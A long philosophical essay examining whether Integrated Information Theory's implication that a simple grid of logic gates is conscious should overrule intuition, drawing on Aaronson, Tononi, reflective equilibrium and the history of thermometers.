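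Grietzer's example has its own weakness. A rival theory could make all the same predictions about human brains and add that nothing without a brain has experiences. Reports from people smelling roses would support both theories equally well, so the case for conscious potato chips would depend on how much simpler Grietzer's theory was. Someone who is very sure that potato chips aren't conscious might reasonably prefer the more complicated theory. Also, no one has a theory like the one Grietzer describes. IIT's proponents can't calculate Φ for a whole brain, let alone derive the smell of a rose from it.

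### Do the negative cases fix the meaning too?

Aaronson's comparisons are less like the grid than they first appear. The bad definition of continuity excludes x² and admits the floor function, and the faulty thermometer reverses the order of hot and cold. In another comment, he compares IIT to a moral theory that permits murdering people for thrills and condemns helping old ladies across the street. Each of these gets the positive examples wrong as well as the negative ones. IIT still counts waking people as conscious, but it also counts the grid, which nobody expected. A closer comparison would be a case in which scientists kept the familiar members of a category and added a surprising one.

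The discovery that whales are not fish overturned one seemingly obvious example and left nearly all the others in place. People grouped whales with fish because they live in the sea and have fins and streamlined bodies. Biologists found that whales breathe air, suckle their young and descend from land mammals, so they belong with cows and dogs. Someone who had used whales as an obvious example of an animal *unlike* cows and dogs would have been mistaken, but biologists could correct the mistake without changing the subject. They still counted cows and dogs as mammals, and cod and trout as fish. If they had announced that cod and trout weren't fish either, people could fairly have asked what they meant by "fish".

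This kind of correction is possible because mammals share a common ancestry that people can refer to before they understand it. Philosophers call such a group a natural kind, meaning a group that exists regardless of how people classify things. Block himself made a similar argument in 1980, when he discussed whether a computer could understand language. According to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we should sometimes overrule our intuitions, and suggested that we might need to revise our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as humans. Block was discussing understanding, but the same could be true of experience if it has an underlying nature that science can discover.

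The whale case shows that a negative example can turn out to be wrong while the word keeps its meaning, but it gives no reason to think that this has happened with the grid. Biologists could dissect a whale and compare its anatomy with a cow's, but no one can check whether the grid has experience by looking inside it.

Science also overturned the negative judgement that ice contains no heat. Its molecules are constantly moving, and melting ice is about 273 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. Physics preserved the comparative judgement that boiling water is hotter than ice. Aaronson's own example about heat is also a comparison. In the first post, he would have accepted slightly conscious circuits and objected only to ones far more conscious than humans. In the second, he lists rocks and walls as not conscious, without adding that they might be slightly so.

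The comparative claim is more likely to be part of what the word means, because it allows for discoveries like the one about ice. But it can count against IIT only if we know what it is for one thing to be more conscious than another. Pautz argued that the theory's proponents had never explained this for the grid. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether IIT reverses the order of humans and grids as the faulty thermometer reverses the order of boiling water and ice.

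The stronger claim is that the grid's lack of any experience helps to fix what "conscious" means. One can test this by asking whether someone could learn the word without being told about objects like the grid. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, tries to define it entirely by examples. His positive examples include seeing text on a page, imagining the Eiffel Tower, feeling sudden fear on the road and dreaming. On this definition, consciousness is the most obvious feature that these share and his negative examples lack.

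He thinks negative examples are an important part of such a definition. If the positive examples all came from people who were awake, a learner might take "conscious" to mean alive or having a brain. But nearly all his negative examples are things that happen inside people without their experiencing them, such as the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fat in the intestine, the release of growth hormone, the unspoken knowledge that six times four is twenty-four, and an image that another image covers too quickly for anyone to see it. He adds that people normally regard dreamless sleep as a complete absence of experience. Someone in dreamless sleep is alive and has a brain, so this example rules out both mistakes.

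These examples include no rocks, walls or circuits. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves open whether snails are conscious, and he says he even wonders whether the United States as a whole is. If he is right, people can learn what consciousness is without any view about the grid, and a theory that counts it as conscious doesn't have to change the meaning of the word.

Aaronson could reply that Schwitzgebel's examples fit both "experience" and "experience in something capable of intelligent behaviour", and that the grid could qualify only under the first. Schwitzgebel anticipates this kind of problem, saying that where two equally obvious concepts fit the examples and one of them settles a disputed question by definition, he means the one that leaves it open. This seems right for a concept meant for use in an investigation. If the word already excluded anything unintelligent, nobody could use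 it to ask whether experience requires intelligence.

Schwitzgebel also considers what would happen if his negative examples were wrong, as some versions of panpsychism imply. Panpsychism is the view that experience is present throughout nature, even in very simple things. He thinks we might still save the concept by saying that consciousness is the feature that the positive examples have and that we wrongly thought the negative ones lacked. But if the positive examples were wrong, and nobody had ever had an experience of seeing, fearing or dreaming, the word would have nothing to refer to. Positive examples therefore do more than negative ones to fix the meaning of "conscious", although we need some negative examples to make clear which feature we mean.

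### How much of the dispute is about words

Aaronson's suggestion to the thousand wise people offers a way to find out whether the dispute is purely verbal. If he and Tononi stopped using the word "conscious", they could still agree about how the grid's gates are wired, how much integration a given formula assigns to them and how they would behave. If the dispute were purely verbal, they would then have nothing left to argue about, like two people who agree about a whale's anatomy and ancestry and differ only over whether to call it a fish. But Tononi would still think there is something it is like to be the grid, and Aaronson would still think there isn't. Both understand "something it is like" from their own experience, so they are disagreeing about the same thing.

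In an update to his first post, Aaronson wrote that his argument assumes that humans have more consciousness than DVD players. If someone rejected this, he would define a new word for the quality that people who aren't under anaesthesia seem to have and DVD players seem not to have. He could do this, but the definition wouldn't settle whether a DVD player feels anything. If DVD players lack the new quality by definition, we can still ask whether they have experiences. If the new word just means experience, he still needs evidence that DVD players don't have it.

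Mennen suspected that there is no definite fact about which things are conscious beyond how people would apply the word after careful thought. If so, the dispute over the grid might be partly about how to use the word. Chalmers rejects Mennen's view, arguing that anyone who accepts that consciousness is real should accept that there are facts about which systems have it. Aaronson can't easily agree with Mennen either, because he argued in the same post that the physical facts don't settle whether anyone experiences anything. On that view, experience is more than a way of talking about physical systems, so there should be a fact about whether the grid has any.

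Much of the disagreement over the separate claim that a large grid is *more* conscious than a human being may be verbal. If Tononi means only that the grid's experience would contain more distinctions and relations, Aaronson could accept that this follows from the theory and still deny that it makes the grid more conscious in the sense that a wide-awake person is more conscious than a half-asleep one.

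But people would still disagree about whether the grid has any experience, whatever words they used. Aaronson's judgement about the grid has the same standing as Block's judgement about the nation of China. It counts against IIT unless there is a good reason to disregard it, and IIT's proponents think their theory provides one.

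## The view that a theory may overrule intuition

Tononi gave his reasons for disregarding the intuition about the grid in "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider", a May 2014 reply that Aaronson shared on his blog. He argued that science has often overturned what seemed obvious, that IIT rests on features of experience that people can check for themselves, and that a grid has the same structure as the experience of empty space.

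Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch don't dismiss intuitions in general, and say that IIT vindicates some associated with panpsychism, such as the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. But they distrust judging unfamiliar things by how closely those things resemble us. Tononi and Boly accept this method for other adults and think it a good first step with other mammals, but warn that it may become useless for things built very differently from us. They would rather develop a theory using people who can report their experiences, and then extend it to other cases. They admit that extending it requires caution, but prefer this to relying on "gut feelings".

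### Copernicus and the motionless Earth

Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should fit the facts, whether or not it fits common sense. He pointed out that people found it obvious for thousands of years that the ground was still, and that astronomers would have rejected Copernicus if they had let that judgement decide the matter. Tononi and Boly repeated the comparison in 2025.

The comparison is good in one respect. The Earth feels motionless because people, buildings and air all move with it, so it would feel the same whether or not it moved. Similarly, a grid that experienced an empty expanse would have no way to show it, so people would judge it unconscious whether or not it was conscious. This may be the kind of reason Block asked for to disregard the intuition.

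But the same defence would work for a theory on which teaspoons are conscious, since teaspoons couldn't show it either. Astronomers had more to go on than the possibility that common sense was wrong. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which the ancient Earth-centred system couldn't produce. In the 1720s James Bradley found that the stars seem to shift slightly over the year because the Earth is moving. Nobody has made a comparable observation of a grid, so the case of Copernicus shows only that the intuition about grids could be wrong. Tononi needs his other arguments to show that a grid is conscious.

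### Five features of experience

IIT starts from features that Tononi and Boly call "axioms", and they hold that every conceivable experience must have them. To test a feature, they try to imagine an experience without it. People can easily imagine an experience without sound or pain, so neither is essential. Space isn't essential either, because someone could have an experience consisting only of a smell.

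Five features pass the test. Each then becomes a "postulate", a requirement about causes and effects that any physical system must meet to support an experience.

| Feature of every experience | Example | Requirement for the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | My view of my bedroom is a view for me | The system must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information: it is this particular experience | Seeing this bedroom differs from every other experience | Its present state must pick out a specific cause and effect |
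| Integration: it is a single whole | I see the left and right sides of the room together | No division into separate parts may leave its causal working intact |
| Exclusion: it has definite limits | My view includes both sides of the room but nothing behind my head | It must consist of a definite set of units |
| Composition: it has an inner structure | I see a hand that is attached to a body and resting on a book | Groups of units within it must have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

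None of these requirements involves intelligence, usefulness or activity. A grid of gates can meet them all, because neighbouring gates affect one another and the grid can't be divided without breaking some of these connections. A heap of sand fails because its grains don't form a single causal whole. If the five requirements are all that experience requires, someone who says a grid is too simple to be conscious is adding a sixth, and needs to give a reason for it.

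### How certain the starting points are

Aaronson didn't fully understand the postulates, didn't necessarily believe the ones he did understand, and couldn't see how they led to Φ. He gave the first complaint the least weight because the failure might have been his own. On the second, he said he was much less confident in any postulate than he was that he and his reader are conscious and his toaster isn't.

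The toaster is a poor test, since IIT's proponents would probably agree with him about it. But he could make the same comparison with the grid, and Tononi and Boly give him some support. They say that denying an axiom leads to absurdity, but denying a postulate doesn't. For example, anyone can coherently describe a system that affects only other things, or one whose borders are arbitrary. The verdict about the grid depends on the postulates, so it can't be as certain as the axioms.

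The axioms themselves are open to question. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Tim Bayne argued that some of them aren't self-evident, and that the self-evident ones are too uninformative to constrain a theory of consciousness. The Brains Blog discussed the paper in its *Symposium on Bayne, “On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness”*.

Integration illustrates both problems. The claim that experience is integrated is hard to deny if it means only that nobody else is having the right-hand half of my visual experience, but many kinds of physical system could satisfy it. People can reasonably doubt the stronger claim that an experience has no parts that could occur separately. If someone imagines a flash and a bang as independent parts of an experience, Tononi and Boly reply that this would be the experience of a "flashbang", which is a whole. If someone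 imagines having a different experience from this one, they reply that it would then be *that* one. No imagined experience could fail such a test, so we can infer little from passing it about how neurons or gates must be connected.

Michael Cerullo, a psychiatrist, made a related criticism in 2015. Tononi had compared a person looking into a dark room with a photodiode, a simple device that detects light. When the photodiode registers darkness, it rules out only light, while the person's experience rules out a vast number of other scenes. Tononi thought this explained why the person is conscious and the photodiode has little or no experience. Cerullo objected that Tononi hadn't justified the step from ruling out possibilities to having experiences, since people differ from photodiodes in many other ways, any of which might be the one that matters. He also invented a deliberately trivial theory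 which, he argued, explained the evidence just as well as IIT. The photodiode example is also awkward for Tononi because it begins with an intuition that a very simple device isn't conscious.

Besides appealing to self-evidence, Tononi and Boly describe the axioms, postulates and other assumptions as parts of an attempt to find a "good explanation" of the facts about consciousness. This reply is reasonable, since scientists often accept assumptions for what they explain. But it makes the postulates hypotheses to be judged by their consequences, including the conscious grid.

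IIT also relies on intuition from the start. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory is meant to preserve the intuitions, familiar from Descartes, that experience is immediate, direct and unified. So Tononi uses some intuitions to overrule others. He has a good reason to rank them this way, because people are directly aware of their own experiences and have no such access to a grid's. But this reason only favours what people can observe in their own experience, and much of IIT goes beyond that.

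### From the postulates to Φ

Aaronson said he had found nothing resembling a derivation of Φ in the papers he had read. By his account, they discussed the postulates in general terms and then presented the formula. He asked why the formula used only divisions into two parts and not three, and why Φ kept changing if the postulates determined it. If the postulates were changing too, he thought people might do better to wait until the postulates settled.

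Virgil Griffith, who had recently completed a PhD under Koch, largely agreed. Aaronson published Griffith's letters in June 2014, in *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*. In them, Griffith agreed "110%" that the lack of a derivation was "a pothole in the theory".

IIT's proponents have since filled in part of the gap. Tononi and Boly say that proponents now have the only measure of a system's information that satisfies the requirements of existence, intrinsicality and information. Proponents have also stated the further principles they need. They measure integration at a system's weakest point because "nothing exists more than the least it exists", and they choose between overlapping systems on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". They also assume that the physical world consists of a finite number of units with a smallest possible size. Otherwise there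 might be no minimum or maximum to find.

These principles may be sensible, but nobody discovers them by examining their own experience. Suppose two overlapping groups of neurons are both highly integrated. According to the exclusion axiom, every experience has definite limits, but each group could meet this condition by having its own experience with its own limits. IIT rules this out with a further rule that only the most integrated of the overlapping groups exists as a conscious whole. Someone could accept the axiom and still reject this rule.

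In October 2025, Tononi and Boly wrote that it "should be possible" to prove that the axioms' physical counterparts, together with these principles, lead to a single result, so they did not yet have a proof.

A slightly different formula might not help Aaronson, though, because many ways of measuring integration would give a large grid a high score. The larger gap is that integration could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. If every experience is integrated, it follows at most that anything conscious must be integrated, not that anything integrated is conscious. The same is true of all five features together.

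IIT's proponents close this gap with what they call an explanatory identity, the proposal that a system's causal structure alone accounts for every property of its experience. Tononi and Boly present this as a conjecture. Without it, the grid could have the five features and still have no experience.

Griffith thought Tononi might have to give up the claim that Φ is sufficient for consciousness if he wanted more scientists to accept IIT. Aaronson pointed out that even then, IIT would still imply that simulating a brain on a two-dimensional grid of gates might produce consciousness, while simulating it on a machine with a one-dimensional tape couldn't, even if the two behaved identically. He found this bizarre but said he could accept it if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to, so he too thinks a theory can sometimes overrule intuition.

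### What someone sees in a blank wall

Readers can try the experiment in Tononi's title by staring at a blank wall. The viewer is aware of many locations, even though the wall seems to offer nothing to describe. Each location is to the left or right of others, above or below them, and nearer to some than to others. The viewer seems to perceive these relations all at once, without working them out. Tononi argued that something physical must have causal relations that match this structure, and that a two-dimensional grid has them whether its elements are on or off.

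Aaronson first took this to mean that a rich experience of a wall is evidence that the wall itself is conscious. He replied that seeing a wall feels like something, but that this doesn't mean being a wall does. Griffith protested that he had never heard Tononi or Koch suggest this. Aaronson agreed that neither of them would, apologised if he had implied otherwise, and said he hadn't been able to find another reading.

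The argument is that the viewer's experience of empty space has a certain structure, so whatever supports it in the brain must have a matching causal structure. Grids have such a structure, and much of the cortex at the back of the brain is wired like a grid. IIT's proponents conclude that to experience empty space is to have this causal structure. If they are right, a grid of gates with the same structure would have the same kind of experience.

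Haun and Tononi (2019) worked out the match in detail in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* They describe the experience of space as made up of "spots", which are regions of any size. Every spot overlaps itself, partly overlaps other spots, joins with them to form larger spots, and contains or lies within others. Ellia, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2021) treat these relations as essential to every experience of space in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*.

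Haun and Tononi then analysed a simulated row of eight on-off units, labelled A to H, each connected to itself and its immediate neighbours. With every unit off, 133 of the 255 possible groups of units had causes and effects that couldn't be reduced to those of their parts. Among them were CDE and DEF, their shared part DE, and their combination CDEF. These groups are related in the same way as two overlapping spots, the spot they share and the larger spot they form. Of the 133 groups, 117 had the relations that Haun and Tononi were looking for. They also tested a network with the same number of units and connections, but wired almost at random. It had 153 irreducible groups, and none of them had all the required relations.

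The comparison shows that not every network produces a match. But the match with the row is less surprising than it seems from the numbers. When units affect only their neighbours, most irreducible groups will be patches of adjacent units, and patches overlap and combine much as regions of space do. Haun and Tononi also acknowledge that introspection can confirm the match only coarsely, because nobody can pick out every tiny spot and relation in their own experience. They infer that the match continues at finer levels.

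One of Aaronson's readers doubted that the experience is as rich as Tononi said. When an image flashes briefly, people take in only a little at first and more as they keep looking. Perhaps they work out how points are related only when they attend to them, and then assume they were aware of these relations all along. Haun and Tononi reply that this kind of processing might explain how people judge distances, but not why the whole expanse feels present at once. Both sides rely on introspection and reach different conclusions.

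The blank wall makes the claim about the grid easier to accept by showing how little experience the grid would have. In a comment on Aaronson's second post, a reader called Will noted that a grid can't feel pain or smell roses according to either IIT or common sense, and that the two differ only on whether it could experience empty space. Will suggested that this narrower question might be a hard case, like x sin(1/x), rather than an obvious one.

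### The objection from the rope

Aaronson preferred a different objection to the blank wall argument. Looking at a rope is also a structured experience, since some points are further left than others and some lie between others. A rope even has a natural order for all its points, which a wall lacks. If the structure of an experience is a reason to think that a grid is conscious, it should also be a reason to think that a row of gates is. But by the early definition, the Φ of a row stays small however long the row gets, so Aaronson concluded that the row isn't conscious according to IIT.

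Aaronson later explained that IIT bothered him because it seemed arbitrary about where to find consciousness, not because it made consciousness widespread. He compared it to a theory of heat on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun, but a popsicle is colder.

Haun and Tononi's later work strengthens his objection in one way. Their main example of a structure that matches the experience of space is itself a row of units. They didn't calculate its Φ, because they were studying what an experience is like rather than how much of it there is. Their result suggests that a row has the right structure for an experience of one-dimensional space. So the difference between the grid and the row is how integrated they are, and the blank wall example can't show that this difference matters. The example can suggest what a grid would experience if it were conscious, but whether the grid is conscious depends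 on the postulates and the explanatory identity.

Tononi could answer part of the objection by pointing out that people see a rope against a two-dimensional background, so grids in the brain could support that experience too. Seeing a rope gives no reason to expect a row of neurons to be conscious by itself. Will suggested a better version of Tononi's argument, which starts from the fact that many brain structures associated with consciousness look like two-dimensional grids. There may be no similar evidence about one-dimensional structures. Also, Tononi's reply didn't mention rows of gates, and on a theory in which consciousness comes in degrees, a low Φ means little experience rather than none.

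Another reader proposed a mathematical reason for treating grids differently from lines. A line has only one path between any two points, while a grid has a huge number. Aaronson answered that one and two dimensions differ in many ways, and that showing any of them matters to consciousness would take a strong argument.

### The defence in 2025

Tononi and Boly think Aaronson rejects conscious grids because they seem too simple. They reply that only a theory tested on human beings can tell us about systems so unlike us. They add that most human experience feels spatial, that only suitably connected grids can explain this feeling, and that damaging or stimulating grid-like areas of the cortex changes people's experience of space. They conclude that grids "in the brain" should be seriously considered as the basis of spatial experience.

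Aaronson could accept this conclusion and still deny that a grid of gates is conscious. The grids in a person's brain connect to systems for memory, attention and action, and the experience of space might depend on those systems too.

In the same overview, Tononi and Boly also discuss cases closer to the isolated grid. They speculate that scientists might one day grow brain tissue organised like the back of the human cortex. They think such tissue could be highly conscious, mostly of space, even if it had no senses and couldn't do anything. They also think a machine made of non-living parts could be conscious if the whole, and each part internally, were integrated in the right way.

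These claims suggest a more direct argument for the conscious grid. Suppose that, while someone looked at a blank wall, surgeons could remove all of the person's brain except the grid-like areas and keep those areas in the same state. They then replace each small cluster of neurons with an electronic unit that is integrated internally, as IIT requires, and affects its neighbours in the same way. According to IIT, the experience would stay the same as long as the system's causal structure did. If the experience of empty space survived both changes, an electronic grid would have it.

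Someone who thinks the grid feels nothing must say at which step the experience would stop. Some scientists think information becomes conscious only when it is broadcast widely across the brain, so they would expect the experience to end when the surgeons removed the other areas. Block thinks experience depends on biological mechanisms, so he might expect it to end when the surgeons replaced the neurons. Either answer would be a better reason to deny that the grid is conscious than its simplicity, because research on brains might show that experience requires the broadcasting or the biological mechanisms that the grid lacks.

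## The view that theory and intuition should correct each other

Brain research depends on judgements about when people are conscious, and its results might change someone's mind about whether the grid is conscious. That person would be using some intuitions to overrule others. Philosophers call this kind of two-way correction reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Under this method, every judgement carries some weight but can be revised.

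### Rules and cases

Nelson Goodman introduced the method, though not its name, in 1955 to explain what justifies the rules of logic. According to the encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with our judgements about particular inferences. This sounds circular, but it allows corrections in both directions. Suppose someone assumes that a wet street always means it has rained. Then a burst pipe floods their street on a dry day, and they give up the rule. Suppose they also feel sure that a coin is due to land tails after five heads in a row. Here they should give up the judgement, because the rule that tosses don't affect one another fits everything else they know about coins.

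John Rawls applied the method to justice in 1971. He started from "considered judgements", which people make when they know the relevant facts, are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He was willing to discard hesitant judgements, and he regarded even the firmest ones, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, as "provisional fixed points".

By this standard, most people's first reaction to the grid isn't yet a considered judgement, because they don't know how the gates are wired or why anyone thinks the grid has experiences. Aaronson knows both and still judges that it feels nothing, so his judgement has a much better claim to be considered.

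A narrow version of the method makes only small changes to the judgements people begin with. Rawls preferred a wide version, which Norman Daniels developed further. This version also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other subjects, which for consciousness would include neuroscience and evolutionary biology. Daniels added that a background theory must have some support besides the judgements it is meant to support. If someone claims that experience requires intelligence, and their only reason is that rocks, walls and grids feel nothing, the claim adds no support to the judgement that grids feel nothing. Evidence from human brains could give IIT's postulates independent support, but only if it favours them over theories on which the grid isn't conscious.

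Peter Singer called the method "close to vacuous" because its defenders can absorb any criticism by treating it as one more thing to consider. T. M. Scanlon replied that the method excludes the view that some class of judgements is justified before the process begins, and the view that some class should be left out of it. Aaronson takes the first view when he writes that a definition which fails on the clear cases must be about something else. A theorist who gave no weight to intuitions about simple devices would hold the second.

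### The price of contradicting common sense

The method doesn't say when a judgement should give way to a theory. The philosopher David Lewis faced this question because he held that other possible worlds are as real as ours, though we can't reach them. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, recalls that other philosophers first met this view with "incredulous stares". Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes the stare as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps mixed with ridicule, with no counterargument, and Lewis remarked that he didn't know how to refute an incredulous stare.

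In 1986 Lewis treated the incredulous stare as a sign of a disadvantage of his theory. Nolan, in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, quotes him as calling the conflict with common sense a "serious cost" but concluding that "the price is right" given the theory's benefits. Lewis accepted that he also had to show that these benefits "cannot be had for less", because people should prefer a less strange theory of possible worlds if it had the same benefits.

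Lewis respected common sense because theorists have limited powers and would do badly if they started again from nothing. He thought it could be wrong, but he treated a few beliefs as non-negotiable, including the belief that sensations exist. He also thought nobody should accept a theory that disagrees with too much of what they believed at the start.

Nolan finds this last restriction too strong. He imagines Adam, who spends his life revising his beliefs as far as Lewis's limit allows and then raises his daughter Belle to hold the beliefs he ends up with. Belle revises them just as far in response to new evidence. Adam's very long-lived brother Carl has followed all the same evidence and arguments from the beginning. It would be odd if Belle could reasonably accept her final view and Carl couldn't. Nolan suggests that any limit should apply to each change of mind, not to the total change.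 On this view, someone who now finds a conscious grid absurd could reasonably come to believe in one after a long series of discoveries, each requiring only a modest change.

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, gives a fuller account of when a theory should override intuition. His example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief is true and justified, so the theory counts it as knowledge. Most philosophers judge that this person doesn't know the time, and they rejected the theory because of cases like this. Weatherson thinks they may have rejected it too quickly.

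He judges a theory by how well it fits people's intuitions, whether it has unacceptable consequences such as arbitrary distinctions, whether it identifies a property that matters elsewhere in our theories, and how simple it is. A theory that contradicted nearly every intuition would be false for that reason, but a theory can survive a few conflicts. These conflicts matter less if the intuitions are weak, if the cases are far-fetched, or if someone can explain why people make the mistake. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained that calling an action voluntary sounds odd when nobody has a reason to ask, but can still be true.

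IIT gets mixed results on these tests. Its verdicts match common sense about waking people and heaps of sand, and its proponents can partly explain the intuition that the grid isn't conscious, since a conscious grid would show no sign of its experience. But Aaronson complains that the theory attributes consciousness arbitrarily, and Φ has no well-defined value for real physical systems.

A bigger difference between the two cases is how much simplicity we would lose by keeping the intuition. Weatherson's defence works if respecting the intuition would force us to replace a simple theory with a complicated and disjointed one. Philosophers have tried for decades, without success, to find a tidy definition of knowledge that handles the stopped clock. But the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely is fairly simple, and it doesn't count the grid as conscious.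 So we can keep the intuition about the grid without losing much simplicity, though such a theory may have strange implications elsewhere.

Weatherson also makes a point that helps IIT. He argues that people could have discovered that whales aren't fish just by learning what most fish have in common, without learning anything new about whales. Similarly, research on brains could show that the grid belongs with conscious things even if nobody detects an experience in a grid. Engineers can already check how a grid's gates affect one another, but we don't yet know whether that kind of structure is what matters for consciousness in brains.

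### How thermometers corrected the hand

Weatherson discusses an objection by Robert Cummins, who thinks we shouldn't trust intuitions because nobody can calibrate them. People could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then looking at the mountains up close, but they can't check an intuition in any similar way.

But people once had no independent check on their sense of hot and cold either, and they still improved on it. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how in his book *Inventing Temperature*. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, the first instruments were thermoscopes, which had no numbers but used the expansion of a fluid to show which of two things was hotter. People had reason to trust these instruments because they mostly agreed with touch.

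Thermoscopes could then correct touch. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout. Chang's "principle of respect" requires a new standard to agree sufficiently with the old one, but the new standard can still correct the old one.

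To put numbers on the scale, instrument makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Their candidates included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still. Boiling water seemed better but was also unreliable. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then boiled at 112.2°C under normal pressure. Steam gave steadier readings, but around 1880 John Aitken discovered that even these depended on dust in the air. Each improvement relied on standards that later work showed to be flawed, a process Chang calls "epistemic iteration".

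Aaronson's imaginary thermometer, which showed boiling water as colder than ice, would fail Chang's test because it contradicts touch where touch is most reliable. The thermoscope in lukewarm water passes because it agrees with touch in most other cases, and here the two hands give conflicting sensations, so at least one must be wrong. The intuition about the grid doesn't contradict itself in this way. The closest parallel is Block's nation of China, where the seemingly obvious answer may depend on how someone describes the case.

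Theories of consciousness that agree on the clear cases may still disagree about the hard ones, just as thermometers that agree at two temperatures can differ widely at others. The NYU notes compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, which all read 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

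Another problem is that the grid lies far outside the range in which anyone can compare a theory with a report. The potter Josiah Wedgwood faced a similar problem with furnaces that were too hot for a mercury thermometer. He measured how much small pieces of clay shrank in the heat, and connected his scale to the ordinary one using the expansion of silver, which could be measured at temperatures that overlapped with both. He concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 degrees Fahrenheit. Critics rejected this, and other methods gave far lower temperatures. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks the critics' methods were no better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

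The grid-like areas of the human cortex play the role for IIT that silver played for Wedgwood, because they share some of the grid's structure and belong to people who can describe what they see. But Wedgwood's mistake shows that extending a scale from only one such link can produce large errors. The case for a conscious grid would be much stronger if several independent methods led to the same conclusion.

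### What could play the thermometer's part

In research on consciousness, reports play the part of the hand. In *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010), Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne suggested how scientists might find a counterpart to the thermometer. They were writing about patients who are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Researchers usually look for evidence in the brain that such a patient can still do something voluntarily, such as imagine playing tennis when asked. A patient who succeeds is probably conscious, but one who fails may be conscious too.

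Shea and Bayne proposed treating consciousness as a natural kind, as biologists treat mammals. Researchers would begin with people whose reports and behaviour show whether they are conscious of something. They would then look for other abilities and kinds of brain activity that regularly accompany consciousness. If many of these occur together, and a single mechanism explains why, that mechanism is a good candidate for what consciousness depends on. Researchers could then look for it in patients who can't respond. They might also conclude that one of their original tests was misleading.

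Later work has taken up the idea. In 2024, Bayne and colleagues included a step-by-step version of it among the ways to validate tests for consciousness in patients, animals and AI systems. Andy McKilliam has argued that scientists could make progress with this kind of reasoning without first deciding which theory of consciousness is true.

The method assumes that consciousness is a single kind. Researchers might discover that its signs don't reliably occur together, or that several unrelated mechanisms produce them. Starting from reports is also risky, because if people have experiences that they can't report, researchers might identify the mechanism for reporting and miss the one for experience.

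Even if the natural-kind method succeeded with humans, it might not help with the grid. In a healthy, waking person, integration comes with living neurons, widely shared information and flexible behaviour, but the grid has only integration. To learn which of these features matter for consciousness, researchers would have to find cases in which only some are present, such as patients with unusual brain damage. Until they do, they can't use the method to tell whether the grid is conscious.

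### Three ways to repair the conflict

A reader could begin with the following five judgements and compare them with IIT. The levels of confidence are only illustrative.

| Judgement | Initial confidence | What IIT implies |
|---|---|---|
| A wide-awake person is conscious | Nearly certain | Agrees |
| A dog in pain is conscious | Very high | Agrees, if the dog's cortex is integrated much as ours is |
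| A large XOR grid has no experience | High | Disagrees |
| The cerebellum has no experience of its own | Fairly high | Agrees |
| A computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would be conscious | Low, and people disagree | Disagrees |

The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Tononi counts this in IIT's favour, because the cerebellum's modules lack the sideways connections that would integrate them.

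Aaronson objected that Tononi can't treat the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as an established fact while refusing to do the same for the grid. For all anyone knows, the cerebellum has its own experience that its owner can't report. Aaronson is much surer that the grid isn't conscious, because he can imagine neuroscientists discovering hidden intelligence in the cerebellum but can hardly imagine them finding any in a grid of XOR gates. Reflective equilibrium supports his demand for consistency. Both judgements should count for something, and anyone who weights them differently should explain why.

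One repair is to accept IIT's verdict and give up the judgement about the grid. This means abandoning one strong intuition about an unfamiliar object, but it keeps the theory as it is, along with its account of why space feels extended. Anyone who accepts the verdict can no longer rule out consciousness in a simple device merely because it does nothing intelligent. By Lewis's standard, they would also have to show that no other theory offers the same benefits with less strangeness.

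The most obvious competitor is a weaker version of IIT, on which a high Φ is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Aaronson allowed that Φ might be "one necessary condition among many". The grid could then have a high Φ and feel nothing. The cerebellum would still be unconscious, because it lacks the required integration. The computer running the simulation would also still be unconscious, so this repair does not resolve the conflict in the last row of the table.

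The weaker theory fits the existing evidence from human brains just as well, because people who are awake presumably meet the other conditions, whatever they are. But it no longer explains why those people are conscious. It can rule systems out, but it can't show that any system is conscious until someone supplies the missing conditions. Adding "and isn't a grid" would give the desired answer without explaining anything. Requiring that the system broadcast information widely would be better, because that idea has independent support from brain research. Proponents would have to give up the claim that experience is just causal structure, though they could still use causal structure to explain what an experience is like in systems that meet all the conditions.

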